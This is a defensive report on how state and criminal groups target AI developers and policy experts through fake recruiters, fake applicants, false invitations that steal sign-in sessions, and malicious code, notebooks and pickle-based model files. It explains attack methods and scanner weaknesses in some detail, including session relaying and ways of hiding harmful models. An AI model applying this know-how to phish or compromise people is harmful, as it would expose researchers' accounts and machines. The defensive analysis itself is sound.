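The agencies assess that the group works under the 313 General Bureau of the Munitions Industry Department, which answers to the central committee of North Korea's ruling party. One piece of published evidence is the group's overlap with the North Koreans who take remote jobs under false identities, the subject of the Japanese Ministry of Finance's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). Both used the same internet addresses to reach laptops kept for them abroad and to apply to a Japanese cryptocurrency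 exchange. Some people do both kinds of work, and identity documents stolen from candidates help others get hired. Security companies differ in how they separate the two. The Hacker News lists Famous Chollima as a name for Contagious Interview, while Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* includes it among names that overlap with the workers, so anyone comparing reports may need to check which activity the name covers.

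### How much of this reaches AI developers?

In this campaign, the group uses AI companies mainly as a disguise. It claims to recruit for them because the jobs are attractive and well paid, and because candidates will not find it odd that an AI company they have never heard of is hiring quickly. It mostly approaches web designers, engineers and specialists in cryptocurrency and blockchain.

Thieves who want money have good reason to target cryptocurrency developers, who may keep a wallet on the same laptop as the coding test, whereas unpublished training code has no ready buyer. The reported lures also suit web developers, since npm serves JavaScript and most machine-learning work uses Python. This difference would do little to protect machine-learning researchers, because a fake test could just as naturally ask them to install a long list of Python packages, and they would probably expect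 it to need more setup than a web project.

The closest published evidence concerns organisations. In January 2026 Recorded Future, which calls the campaign PurpleBravo, listed AI among the sectors of 20 potential victim organisations, alongside cryptocurrency, financial services and software development. It did not identify any of them as a developer of frontier models. An AI company on such a list may be a small one that builds a product on somebody else's model, and potential victims may not have been compromised. Recorded Future also judged that in several cases candidates had probably run the malicious code on company devices, so an employee's private job search can put their employer at risk.

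The September advisory includes the same warning. According to The Hacker News, the agencies wrote that an infection gives the group opportunities to enter victims' employers, spy on them and steal their intellectual property, but this is not a list of known cases. Greig gives firmer support for the first step, entering an employer. The attackers kept their access to victims' devices in the hope that the victims would later get jobs at other technology companies, and at least one blockchain company has confirmed that a version of this tactic led to a damaging theft.

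New employees are a plausible route into an AI developer for attackers who pose as recruiters. Suppose an engineer runs the attackers' code on her home computer during a fake interview in March, never learns that the interview was fake, and joins an AI company in June. If she signs in to a work account from the same computer, the attackers may get a session cookie for a company they had never heard of when they chose her. A background check would not reveal the problem, because she has done nothing wrong. Giving new staff a clean company laptop and refusing sign-ins from personal machines would block much of this route, though it would inconvenience people who like to read work messages on their home computers.

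Dream Job is a better guide than Contagious Interview to why attackers might target AI engineers. Its operators targeted drone makers to get their designs. An intelligence service that wanted training methods could similarly target AI engineers, sending them a coding test instead of a PDF. Nobody has published a case of this, but that is weaker evidence that it hasn't happened than it would be elsewhere, because if a candidate ran the test at home, the AI company would have no file to examine and might not know about the attack.

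### When the applicant is false

An attacker can also reverse the pretext by applying for a job. The company is expected to open the applicant's file, since it can't assess a candidate without reading the CV.

The closest case to AI development comes from Taiwan's chip industry. In *Phish and Chips* (July 2025), Proofpoint described a suspected China-aligned group, UNK_FistBump, that wrote to recruitment and human-resources staff at companies that design, make and package semiconductors. The sender posed as a graduate student looking for work and used compromised email accounts at Taiwanese universities. The supposed CV led to malware, either Cobalt Strike, a commercial intrusion-simulation tool that real intruders often misuse, or a custom backdoor called Voldemort.

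The stolen accounts made the persona hard to check because the messages came from a real university's mail system. Calling the department might have exposed the persona, but companies don't call a university about every student who sends a CV.

Criminals use the method too. In June 2025, DomainTools described how FIN6, a group known for financial crime, posed as job seekers on LinkedIn and Indeed and directed recruiters to personal websites that supposedly held their CVs but delivered a backdoor called More_eggs. Unlike an attachment, a website lets attackers show malware to visitors who look like recruiters and a harmless page to everyone else, including automated scanners.

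Neither report concerns an AI developer. The people who sought jobs at Anthropic under false identities apparently wanted to be hired, but an applicant like the one in Taiwan only needs someone to open the CV.

The damage from a malicious CV or code portfolio depends partly on who opens it. At a large company, a recruiter's computer holds candidates' personal details but probably no training code, and the recruiter may use a system that displays CVs without running anything in them. In research groups, which often work less formally, a professor reads emails from prospective doctoral students, and a team leader looks through an intern's repository, on the same laptop they use for research. An application portal that converts documents to plain images would remove most of the risk from CVs with little inconvenience to applicants. It would not help with a portfolio of code, which a careful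 assessor may want to run.

### Recruiters who only want answers

Some fake recruiters are intelligence officers, or people working for them, who pose as headhunters and consultancies to find people with useful knowledge who might sell some of it. Their approach begins much like Contagious Interview, but they never send anything to open, and it ends with a paid report or a conversation.

Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of a foreign power. He had set up a fake consulting company and advertised jobs online. According to the Justice Department, he received more than 400 CVs, about 90 per cent from American military and government staff with security clearances. He passed the interesting ones to Chinese intelligence officers. He also paid some people to write reports, telling them that the clients were in Asia. The officers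 had asked him for non-public information on several subjects, including artificial intelligence.

The CVs were valuable even when their senders went no further, because a good CV names projects, tools, managers and dates, which is most of what someone else would need to know to approach the sender later. A first report on a harmless public subject gives the writer an ordinary reason to accept money and makes the next, slightly more specific question harder to refuse.

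Official warnings suggest that the practice is common. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in 2023 that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. That figure is hard to interpret because MI5 has not explained how it counts an approach. It may include unanswered messages, which presumably take little work to send. In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned current and former government employees that foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, were posing as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks. That November MI5 alerted members of Parliament to two LinkedIn profiles of supposed headhunters that it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. China's embassy in London called the allegation a fabrication.

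These warnings went mainly to people in government and politics. They apply to AI researchers more readily than the cryptocurrency thefts do, because the target is the person's knowledge. An engineer who explains on a paid call why a training run failed could reveal more than a thief would find on the engineer's laptop.

The pretext is plausible because it resembles a legitimate business. Expert networks pay specialists by the hour to talk to investors, who often stay anonymous, and these networks also recruit through LinkedIn. A spy may offer similar fees and ask similar questions. Reputable networks ask experts not to discuss confidential matters, but a spy can send the same warning and then ignore it.

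Employers can require approval for outside consulting, and many already do. This rule works better for paid reports than for job interviews, because applicants have to describe past work to be taken seriously and won't ask their current employer for permission. A hiring manager at a real competitor may also ask for more than the applicant should share. Before the call, an engineer can decide which parts of a project are already public and discuss only those, whoever is asking.

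## How do false invitations to collaborate, advise or speak work?

A false invitation asks an expert for advice, a contribution or a talk, and the sender often includes nothing malicious until the expert accepts. The most detailed published case in AI is that of TA419, a China-aligned group that posed as prominent people in AI policy in messages to American experts in the field in 2026. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (1 October 2026) was the first public report on the group. Iranian groups had already used similar invitations, in one case against computer science professors.

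### Whose names TA419 used

From 8 July 2026, TA419 sent emails impersonating Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House's science and technology office. It then impersonated Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026) describes two pretexts: an invitation to join a fictitious AI policy advisory committee, and a request for help with a report on supply chains and export controls for AI, supposedly for the Senate's foreign relations committee.

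Policy experts influence governments partly by sitting on committees and commenting on reports, so they have good reason to accept invitations to do so. The work is often unpaid, so there may be no contract or invoice to check. A former official could also plausibly be gathering experts for a new project.

In February, TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Otto (2026) points out in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* that the subject was highly controversial at the time. An analyst who had written about it would not have been surprised to hear from the company. The attackers could have found both the topic and a suitable recipient by reading the news.

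Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a University of Pennsylvania centre on media, technology and democracy, received an email from "Parker" inviting him to join a new AI policy project, according to the Reuters story *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (AsiaOne, 2026). He told Reuters that it "felt slightly, nebulously off", so he asked others in the field and learned that the sender was an impostor. The real Parker knew of two people who had received such messages.

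Attackers who impersonate a real person risk exposure if someone asks that person whether they sent the message. Engler asked because of a vague feeling, and he probably had more people to ask than a junior analyst would. The experts most pleased by an invitation from a former White House official may also be the least likely to know her.

### From a reply to a stolen session

TA419 sent a link only to people who replied. The shortened link supposedly led to more information, but it first opened a site that the attackers controlled, which displayed a loading screen for OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service. Cloudflare Turnstile, a common tool for telling people from bots, ran behind the screen, so an automated scanner that followed the link might get no further. Microsoft (2026) thought a similar check in another campaign was probably meant to obstruct automated analysis.

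People who passed the check reached a second site with what looked like a shared OneDrive folder. When they clicked on a document, a Chrome window seemed to open with a Microsoft sign-in form. The attackers had drawn this window inside the web page, using an open-source tool called Frameless BitB. Such a window can include a fake address bar that shows a correct Microsoft address, so a target who has learned to check the address may check the wrong bar. The browser's real address bar still shows the attackers' site.

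The attackers used adversary-in-the-middle phishing for the sign-in. Their server relayed the password and one-time code to Microsoft, which sent the session cookie back to that server because it had made the sign-in request.

The one-time code works as designed, but it proves only that the person with the phone is taking part in the sign-in, not that the browser on the other end belongs to that person. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sign-in also passes conditional access checks, which enforce an organisation's rules about how its staff may sign in.

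TA419 had added its own script to the tool. The script let the attackers watch the session live and see how far each target had got. It entered one-time codes automatically, which matters because they expire quickly. It also accepted Microsoft's offer to keep the user signed in, so that a stolen session would last longer.

A victim who realises what has happened will probably change the password first, but this may not sign the thief out. Microsoft gave this warning about a different campaign, against energy companies, whose victims also had to revoke active sessions and delete inbox rules that the attackers had created to avoid detection. Such a rule can, for example, hide replies before the account's owner reads them.

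Session theft has become common, so it is not a sign of a government at work. The Hacker News' *Mirage2FA Surge Hits 4,500 US and EU Companies* (2026) describes a phishing operation against Microsoft 365 accounts with more than 9,000 potential session thefts, though these are not confirmed. TA419's campaign was unusual mainly for its personas and the small number of people it wrote to.

### Why filters find nothing in the first email

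Mail filters look for malicious links and attachments, and for senders with a bad reputation. TA419's first emails had no malicious link and read like ordinary professional invitations. A filter strict enough to block them for their content would also block many real invitations. SweetSpecter attached its malware to the first email, which gave OpenAI's controls something they could detect and block.

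The filter could still catch the attack when the link arrives, but the link comes in a reply to a message that the target wrote, and some mail systems treat people whom a user has written to as safer than strangers. The shortened address hides the destination, and the bot check can hide the page behind it. TA419 also ran its sites through Cloudflare's network, which conceals the server where a site is hosted. An organisation can't simply block that network because many legitimate sites use it.

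The reply also changes what the target expects. Someone who would never open a stranger's link may open one after agreeing to join a committee, because they expect to receive its papers. Being asked to sign in before reading a shared document is also normal in most offices.

Waiting for a reply helps attackers avoid filters and lets them reveal their phishing site only to people who have already believed the pretext, which leaves fewer chances for someone to report it. But most strangers may never answer, and somebody has to correspond with those who do. This would be slow for a criminal who needs thousands of victims, so it better suits a group that wants the mailboxes of a few particular experts.

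### How strong is the evidence against TA419?

Proofpoint told Reuters that the recent targeting involved fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations. It did not name them or say whether the attackers had got into any accounts. The description of the phishing kit explains what would have happened to someone who signed in, but it is not evidence that anyone did. Engler did not fall for the email, and the outcome for the other targets is unknown.

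The targets worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Proofpoint thought this suggested an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". TA419 has pursued think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025, and Otto reports that its attention to AI appears to extend an older interest in defence, energy and foreign policy. It has also registered web addresses that imitate those of the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, and the World Economic Forum. The group therefore seems to be spying on policy experts and to have added AI to its subjects, which makes this case weak evidence that anyone uses false invitations to steal training methods.

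AI developers still have some reason to worry about TA419. Policy experts correspond with AI companies, and their mailboxes may contain drafts and comments that those companies would prefer to keep private. A stolen account is also more convincing than an invented persona. In the energy campaign, Microsoft found that the phishing email came from a trusted organisation's real address, which the attackers had probably compromised. Someone with a think-tank scholar's account could write to the scholar's contacts at an AI developer in the same way, though nobody has reported TA419 doing so.

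"China-aligned" is a weaker label than "Chinese spies" or "Chinese hackers", which news headlines used for the group. According to AsiaOne, Proofpoint based its label on the group's malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets, which matches the priorities of Chinese intelligence. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, especially together, but they do not show who gave the orders. Otto notes that Proofpoint does not directly link the activity to China's government. Parker, whose name the attackers borrowed, thought Chinese involvement made sense given the competition over AI, but offered no separate evidence.

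### Iranian groups and the computer science professors

Iranian operators were impersonating scholars years before TA419 appeared. In 2021 Charming Kitten, also known as TA453, posed as academics at the University of London's School of Oriental and African Studies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of academics focusing on the Middle East* (2021) records that the attackers wanted researchers on the Middle East to hand over sensitive information or download malware. The Jerusalem Post reported at the time that they also used legitimate websites they had compromised and showed an interest in targets' mobile numbers. A phone number lets an attacker move the conversation to a channel that the target's employer does not monitor.

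The case closest to machine-learning research came in June 2025, during the war between Iran and Israel. Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025) describes approaches to prominent computer science and cybersecurity experts at leading Israeli universities. Educated Manticore is Check Point's name for a group that overlaps with Charming Kitten. Check Point believes the group works for the intelligence organisation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

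The attackers posed as employees of cybersecurity companies or as assistants to technology executives, and asked for a meeting. Some wrote by email and others on WhatsApp, which university mail filters don't inspect. As with TA419, the first message never contained a link. The attackers replied promptly and persuasively, asked for the target's email address, and then sent a supposed meeting link that led to an imitation of Google's sign-in page with that address already filled in. Real sign-in pages often fill in a returning user's address, so this made the fake page look more familiar.

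This kit could also relay a real sign-in, with separate screens for passwords, text-message codes, authenticator apps and the prompts that ask a user to tap "yes" on a phone. It recorded every keystroke as the target made it, so it captured a typed password even if the target closed the page without submitting it.

Some of the meeting links led to a page that the attackers had made with Google Sites, a free service for building web pages, so the address belonged to Google. The page showed a picture of a Google Meet page, and clicking on it took the target to the false sign-in page.

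Several targets noticed something wrong. One saw the sender's surname spelled two different ways, and another refused to use a meeting link that required a password. A third offered a genuine meeting link, but the attackers insisted on using their own. Other researchers can easily suggest a link themselves, since most genuine correspondents won't mind whose video call they join. A refusal is a warning sign but not proof of an attack, because some companies require their staff to use one system.

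Published examples like these probably make the attackers look clumsier than they are, because only targets who notice a mistake can pass the messages to a security company. Check Point does not report that any professor lost an account, but it mentions reports that the group's false meeting invitations compromised the accounts of Israeli journalists.

One WhatsApp message proposed meeting in Tel Aviv. Check Point thought the proposal might be meant to get the recipient to agree quickly to an online meeting, which would seem easier. Given the history of Iranian operations, it could not rule out that the campaign also involved physical operations. A researcher who receives such an invitation may therefore face a risk to physical safety as well as account security.

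The attackers targeted computer science professors but may not have wanted their research. Check Point presents the campaign as part of a wartime effort that also targeted journalists, and expects the group to keep stealing identities and credentials that serve the Iranian government's interests. According to Check Point's *Educated Manticore Reemerges*, the group has also posed as well-known news organisations, including The Washington Post and The Economist. The case is good evidence that a state-aligned group will put effort into approaching computer scientists at universities, but much weaker evidence that it is interested in machine-learning researchers' models or methods.

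### When the impostor checks the target

Proofpoint's *Crossed wires* describes another campaign from the summer of 2025, by a group that Proofpoint calls UNK_SmudgedSerpent. The attackers posed as Suzanne Maloney, an Iran expert who directs the foreign policy programme at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They sent more than 20 people at another think tank the same proposal to collaborate on social change in Iran, even though some of the recipients worked on advanced technology or global health.

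Writing to several colleagues at once was careless, since they could compare emails. An expert on semiconductors might also wonder why Maloney wanted help with Iranian society. In its later campaigns the group wrote to one person at a time, but it still made odd mistakes. One academic received a request for help from "Maloney" and, a week later, identical text from "Patrick Clawson", a director at the Washington Institute, another think tank.

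After one target replied, the false Maloney insisted on verifying the target's identity before continuing. Proofpoint found this more cautious than the behaviour it had seen from TA453. The attackers may have wanted to avoid talking to a security researcher. The demand also helps the pretext, because people busy proving who they are may forget to check who is asking.

The attackers then arranged a meeting and sent a link, supposedly to the meeting documents, that opened a fake Microsoft 365 sign-in page. When the target expressed suspicion, the attackers removed the password requirement. The target could then access a set of files, one of which installed a legitimate remote management program that gave the attackers control of the computer. If a target complains about a suspicious page and gets a new link, the attackers may therefore only have changed methods.

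Proofpoint could not determine who was behind this activity, so it gave it a separate, temporary name. The group's opening emails resembled TA453's, its web addresses resembled those of a second Iranian group, and its use of remote management software resembled that of a third. The overlap could come from contractors sharing staff or suppliers, or from cooperation between agencies.

The law firm Paul Hastings describes another Iranian method, in which several invented people take part in the same conversation. A target who wonders whether the first correspondent is genuine sees a second one treating that person as a colleague. This apparent confirmation is worthless if the same attackers run both accounts, so Engler's check was better because he chose whom to ask.

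### Reporters and a congressman

Kimsuky, a North Korean group, has posed as a reporter seeking comment on current events to approach academics and think-tank staff. It stole credentials that it later used for wider espionage, according to Paul Hastings. A request for comment resembles TA419's request for feedback, and experts have similar reasons to answer it. Journalists work to deadlines, which gives an impostor an excuse to press for a quick reply. An expert's frank answer may be useful to an intelligence service even if the expert never opens a link.

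The most senior persona among these cases was John Moolenaar, chair of the US House committee on competition with China. In July 2025, attackers sent emails in his name to government agencies, business groups, law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government, according to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025). Some recipients were involved in US-China trade negotiations. The same attackers also posed as the US-China Business Council, according to The Hacker News (2025), which calls the group TA415, Proofpoint's name for it.

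TA415's lures included fake draft legislation. As with an unpublished manuscript, the recipient can't look up a draft bill and may feel honoured to see it early. SecureWorld's *China-Linked APT41 Targets U.S. Trade Policy Stakeholders in Cyber Espionage* (2025) reports that the campaign coincided with trade talks in Sweden and that the attachments carried malware, so TA415 did not need a fake sign-in page. The attackers hid their activity by using cloud services and developer tools, which would look especially ordinary on an engineer's computer.

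That January, attackers posing as representatives of ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company, had tried to steal Microsoft 365 credentials from the committee's own staff.

Analysts have a more specific account of TA415 than of TA419. SecurityWeek identifies TA415 as a private government contractor in Chengdu that operates as Chengdu 404 Network Technology. Contract work for a government is stronger evidence of a link to it than targets that suit Chinese interests, but it would not prove that an official approved the Moolenaar emails. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement and said American officials were making accusations without solid proof.

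### Conference papers and invented events

Some of the evidence for conference lures comes from SugarGh0st, the malware in the SweetSpecter case. In 2024 Cisco Talos found other SugarGh0st samples with academic decoy documents. These included a registration form for a conference run by a body called the Universal Research Cluster, an abstract of a paper for the ICCSE conference, and material about a political science and international relations conference.

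A decoy's subject suggests what the victim expected to see, but here it is limited evidence of who the targets were. Talos had the samples but did not publish the emails that presumably delivered them or identify who received the conference documents. Most of the other decoys concerned foreign ministries and embassies. A diplomat might attend a conference on international relations, so a conference form does not necessarily mean the target was a scientist.

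Criminals can also use fake events to target a much wider audience. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* described websites for nonexistent events, including an OpenAI livestream and an Anthropic presentation at a large Amazon conference. Visitors could supposedly claim a free ChatGPT subscription or SpaceX shares by signing in with a Microsoft or Google account. Push Security, which found the sites, did not know how people were reaching them. The prizes suggest that the attackers were targeting any employee with a work account rather than researchers in particular.

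Visitors who chose Google got a relayed sign-in like TA419's. Those who chose Microsoft first faced device-code phishing. Microsoft lets people sign in on a device without a convenient keyboard, such as a television, by typing a short code into a web page on another device. The attackers started such a sign-in themselves and gave the visitor the code. When the visitor typed it into Microsoft's real page and approved the request, Microsoft gave the attackers access. Checking the page's address does not help, because the address is genuine. The attackers' site then sent the visitor to a false Microsoft page to collect a password and session cookie as well.

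The attackers rented both tools from phishing services, so they did not need to build a kit like TA419's. Other groups have placed their invitations on real event platforms. In July 2026 the security company ANY.RUN reported false events under the names of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic on Zoom event pages, and Cofense later found false Anthropic invitations sent through GoTo Webinar. An invitation from a real platform can pass a filter and look safe to a reader who checks only the sender's domain.

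Machine-learning researchers could be vulnerable to a more specialised version. They use many different websites to review papers, join programme committees and arrange workshop talks, often with a separate account for each, so they would expect to sign in somewhere unfamiliar after accepting an invitation. If the conference has a known site, a researcher can type its address instead of following the link.

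Most dubious conference invitations are attempts to get money, not espionage. Some organisers run worthless conferences to collect registration fees, and some fraudsters pose as the hotel agent for a real conference to get card details. They target anyone who will pay, so their emails often praise recipients for contributions to fields they have never worked in. TA419's invitations matched the recipient's field, and Proofpoint's accounts mention no fee. Academics who have learned to delete emails from fraudsters and worthless conferences may therefore be no better at recognising invitations like TA419's.

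The request in a false invitation is a better guide to the sender's motive than the quality of the invitation. A demand for a fee or a hotel deposit points to fraud, and a victim who has paid should call the bank. A request to sign in, open a file or give an unpublished opinion is more useful to a spy, although ordinary criminals also want sign-ins. Someone who has typed a work password into a fake page should tell the employer's security team immediately, without first trying to work out whether a spy or a criminal was responsible. Proofpoint advises experts TA419 targets to treat unexpected messages about their subject as a possible pretext, and to check them through another channel before replying.

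## What can go wrong when a stranger sends a repository, dataset or model to review?

Once a researcher agrees to collaborate, the stranger usually sends something to review. Unlike reading a manuscript, reviewing a code repository, dataset or trained model often means running the stranger's code, sometimes before the researcher has read any of it. That code runs with the researcher's own permissions, so the attacker doesn't need a fake sign-in page to gain access.

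North Korean operators have used shared code to target real people since at least January 2021. Malicious models have also appeared on public sites, but with no known victims. Most of the evidence about AI coding agents comes from experiments.

### How opening a project can run it

Most research code depends on packages that other people wrote. A repository lists them in a file, and one command downloads and installs them all. Some packages run a script during installation, often for a good reason such as compiling a component for the user's computer. A malicious package can do the same, so the researcher may run the attacker's code before starting the project. Reading the repository does not reveal the malicious script, as with the npm packages in false coding tests.

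Researchers often share analyses as notebooks, which combine text, code and results. Opening a notebook doesn't normally run its code, but a reviewer who wants to reproduce a chart will probably press the button that runs every cell. A harmful line is easy to miss in a long notebook, especially among cells that download data or install packages.

Code editors can start programs too. In Visual Studio Code, a project's settings folder can define tasks that start as soon as somebody opens the project. The editor first prompts the user to confirm that they trust the authors. Someone who declines can still read the code, with tasks turned off. Many people will accept, because they want to work on the project and some of the editor's features stay off until they accept.

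Some datasets come with a loading script, a small Python program that downloads the raw files and arranges them into a table. A researcher who thinks of the dataset as rows of text may not realise that loading it runs a program.

Loading a model file can run an attacker's commands, even though a trained model is mostly numbers. Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which also stores instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. According to *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the instructions that matter for security are those that import a function from a Python library, call it with values taken from the file, or change something outside the model. Ordinary models need such instructions to rebuild their layers, but an attacker can use them to import a function that runs system commands and give it any command they choose.

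Safetensors, a newer format, contains no such instructions. The file holds the numbers and a description of their names, types and shapes, so loading it only copies data into memory. The file cannot take over the computer unless the loading software has a bug, but the model may still give bad answers.

A model saved in safetensors can still come with code in separate files. New designs often need Python files that define how the model's weights fit together, and the transformers library runs those files if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. That is only 1.74 per cent, but their examples include DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open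 models, so a stranger's request to turn the option on is not suspicious in itself.

### Campaigns that sent code to real people

The 2021 case most closely resembles researchers' ordinary work. Weidemann (2021), in *New campaign targeting security researchers*, described operators who posed as vulnerability researchers to approach real ones. Google's Threat Analysis Group, which published the report, attributed the campaign to a government-backed entity based in North Korea but did not explain how it reached that conclusion.

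The operators set up a research blog and several Twitter accounts that promoted one another's posts. The blog analysed flaws that were already public and published guest posts by real researchers who did not know who ran it. The operators also posted a video of a supposed attack on Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. When commenters pointed out that the video was fake, another of the operators' accounts insisted that it was real.

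After some conversation, the operators would ask a target to work with them on a software flaw, then send a project for Visual Studio, a Microsoft programming tool. The project contained source code for exploiting the flaw, as a collaborator would expect, and an extra file of compiled code. Visual Studio lets a project's author attach commands to the build, the step that turns source code into a program. When the target built this project, one of those commands ran the extra file, which was malware and immediately contacted the operators' servers. Reading only the source code, however carefully, would not have revealed the malware.

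Weidemann does not report how many people opened the project. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Alejandro Caceres, who owned a security company, opened it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from his own, so it did no real harm. He was frustrated because a friend had vetted the sender.

In the compromises that Google confirmed, several researchers followed a link to the operators' blog, and malware appeared on their fully updated computers shortly afterwards. Google could not say how it got there, but refusing to run a stranger's code would not have protected the researchers.

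GitHub's *Security alert* (2023), published on 18 July, described a similar approach to employees of technology firms. The attackers posed as developers or recruiters on GitHub, LinkedIn, Slack and Telegram, sometimes using accounts they had taken from real people. They invited targets to collaborate on a repository, such as one for a media player or a cryptocurrency trading tool, and persuaded them to download and run the code. The code depended on malicious npm packages, which downloaded more malware.

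The attackers often published a package only when they sent an invitation, which left scanners and other users little time to examine it. Some of the repositories were private, so outsiders could not inspect them either. This would not seem strange to a researcher, because people routinely keep unpublished work in private repositories.

GitHub attributed the campaign with high confidence to Jade Sleet, a group that works to support North Korean objectives. The security company Phylum had analysed the malware independently and reached matching results. GitHub listed 29 malicious packages but did not say how many people had run them. Many of the targets worked in cryptocurrency, blockchain or online gambling, and a few worked in cybersecurity.

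By the end of 2025, the North Korean operators behind Contagious Interview, a campaign of fake job interviews, were also using editor tasks. The Hacker News credits the first disclosure, in December 2025, to the group OpenSourceMalware. In April 2026, the security company Trend Micro described the technique. The candidate receives a repository on GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket as a coding test, opens it in Visual Studio Code and accepts the trust prompt. A task then automatically runs part of the code, even if the candidate meant to read it first.

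Jamf's *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* adds that some projects hid disguised JavaScript in dictionary files, where a reader is unlikely to look for code. Trend Micro notes that Microsoft and another security company, Abstract Security, also documented the use of editor tasks, so the evidence for the method comes from more than one investigator. OpenSourceMalware recommends turning off automatic tasks in the editor's settings, which barely inconveniences a reviewer.

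None of these accounts identifies a target who worked on machine learning. The security researchers targeted in 2021 are probably the best comparison, because they also examined unfamiliar code for work. They knew far more about malware than most machine-learning researchers do, yet some trusted the operators enough to discuss a joint project.

### What scans of model hubs found

Anyone can upload a model to a public hub such as Hugging Face. An attacker can upload a malicious model and wait for someone to download it, or send the link to a specific person. A scan of the hub can count malicious files but can't detect the messages that may have led people to them.

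*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs each model in a separate process and records what the model does to the computer. The tool looks for harmful sequences of actions, such as reading a private key and then sending data to an outside server. Ali and Case ran it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600, and none among the 30,000 from ModelScope or the 10,000 from Kaggle.

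Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2 that should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was only about 10 kilobytes. Loading it gave a remote attacker a command line on the user's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the platform's scanners had flagged it. The other collected details about the user's computer and sent them to outside servers. By 19 August, after checking 224,164 more models, Ali and Case had found another 105 malicious ones, including two more they considered real-world malware.

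They do not identify anyone whose computer these files infected. The download counts do not show whether anyone was infected, because automated scanners and security researchers download models too. One of the later files was downloaded 126 times within an hour of its upload, which looks more like automated traffic than people discovering an unknown model.

Pickle is still common in legitimate models. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. They found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3 per cent, including models from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files "unsafe", but the researchers inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. Most were object-detection models that used an ordinary Python function that is also useful to attackers. The researchers also found nothing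 malicious in 685 pickle files without a valid scan result, but they did not inspect by hand the thousands of files labelled "safe" or "caution".

Most scanners read a model file without running it, and compare the functions it imports with a list of dangerous or permitted ones. Ali and Case tested four of these, including PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, alongside their own tool:

| Scanner | Detections among the 41 malicious models | False alarms among 252 harmless test files |
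|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score on the 41 models means little, because ModelShield itself found them. In a more informative check on 10,000 models, the other scanners together flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed that eight of these were malicious. ModelShield had missed three of the eight, so its count of 41 is probably too low. The other 557 were false alarms, about 70 for every malicious model. A researcher who sees that many false warnings will soon start to ignore them.

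Counts also depend on what the counter considers malicious. ModelShield flagged only 47 of the 84 files labelled malicious in the same test collection. Of the 37 it missed, 16 only printed text, which suggests that somebody made them as demonstrations. Pattern matching can be even more misleading. Siddiq and colleagues searched for known signs of malware in the Hugging Face repositories that had custom code and got matches in 2,562 of them, but about 83 per cent of the individual matches were for a 3D graphics file format. The number of flagged repositories could therefore exaggerate the danger many times over.

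An attacker can test a file against the public scanners before uploading it. Ali and Case collected 29 published ways of hiding a harmful model, and no scanner that only reads files caught all of them. Most were laboratory demonstrations, but the fake Qwen2 model used one of the methods, an old PyTorch packaging format, in what Ali and Case believe was its first documented use in a real attack. ModelShield caught all 29 because the harmful action produces the same operating-system activity however the attacker hides it. It would still miss a file that does nothing until it gets a particular date or input.

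Qin and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms in another way. Their scanner, DITTO, steps through a file's pickle instructions without executing the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge whether each suspicious function is there to rebuild the saved model. In their own test set, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. Nobody has yet reported how it performs against attackers who know that a language model will check their file.

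### What the platforms changed, and what remains exposed

Before version 2.6, the loading function in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, ran whatever instructions a pickle file contained. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* calls this "inherently unsafe". By default, the function now refuses files that need anything beyond weights and a limited list of approved functions. The developers illustrated the danger with an attack on large computing clusters by an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. That case involved an insider, so it is not evidence that strangers send such files to researchers.

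A user can turn the protection off, and a stranger can ask them to by saying that the model won't load otherwise. This is often true of harmless models too. According to Qin and colleagues, PickleBall, an academic tool that also permits only approved functions, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

The safer loader has also had bugs. OSV's *PyTorch*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a researcher got the loader to run commands with the protection on. Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, recorded another flaw, fixed in PyTorch 2.10.0, that could let a malicious file corrupt memory and perhaps run code. Neither source reports attacks on users. The flaws matter most to researchers who keep an old version of PyTorch because a project depends on it.

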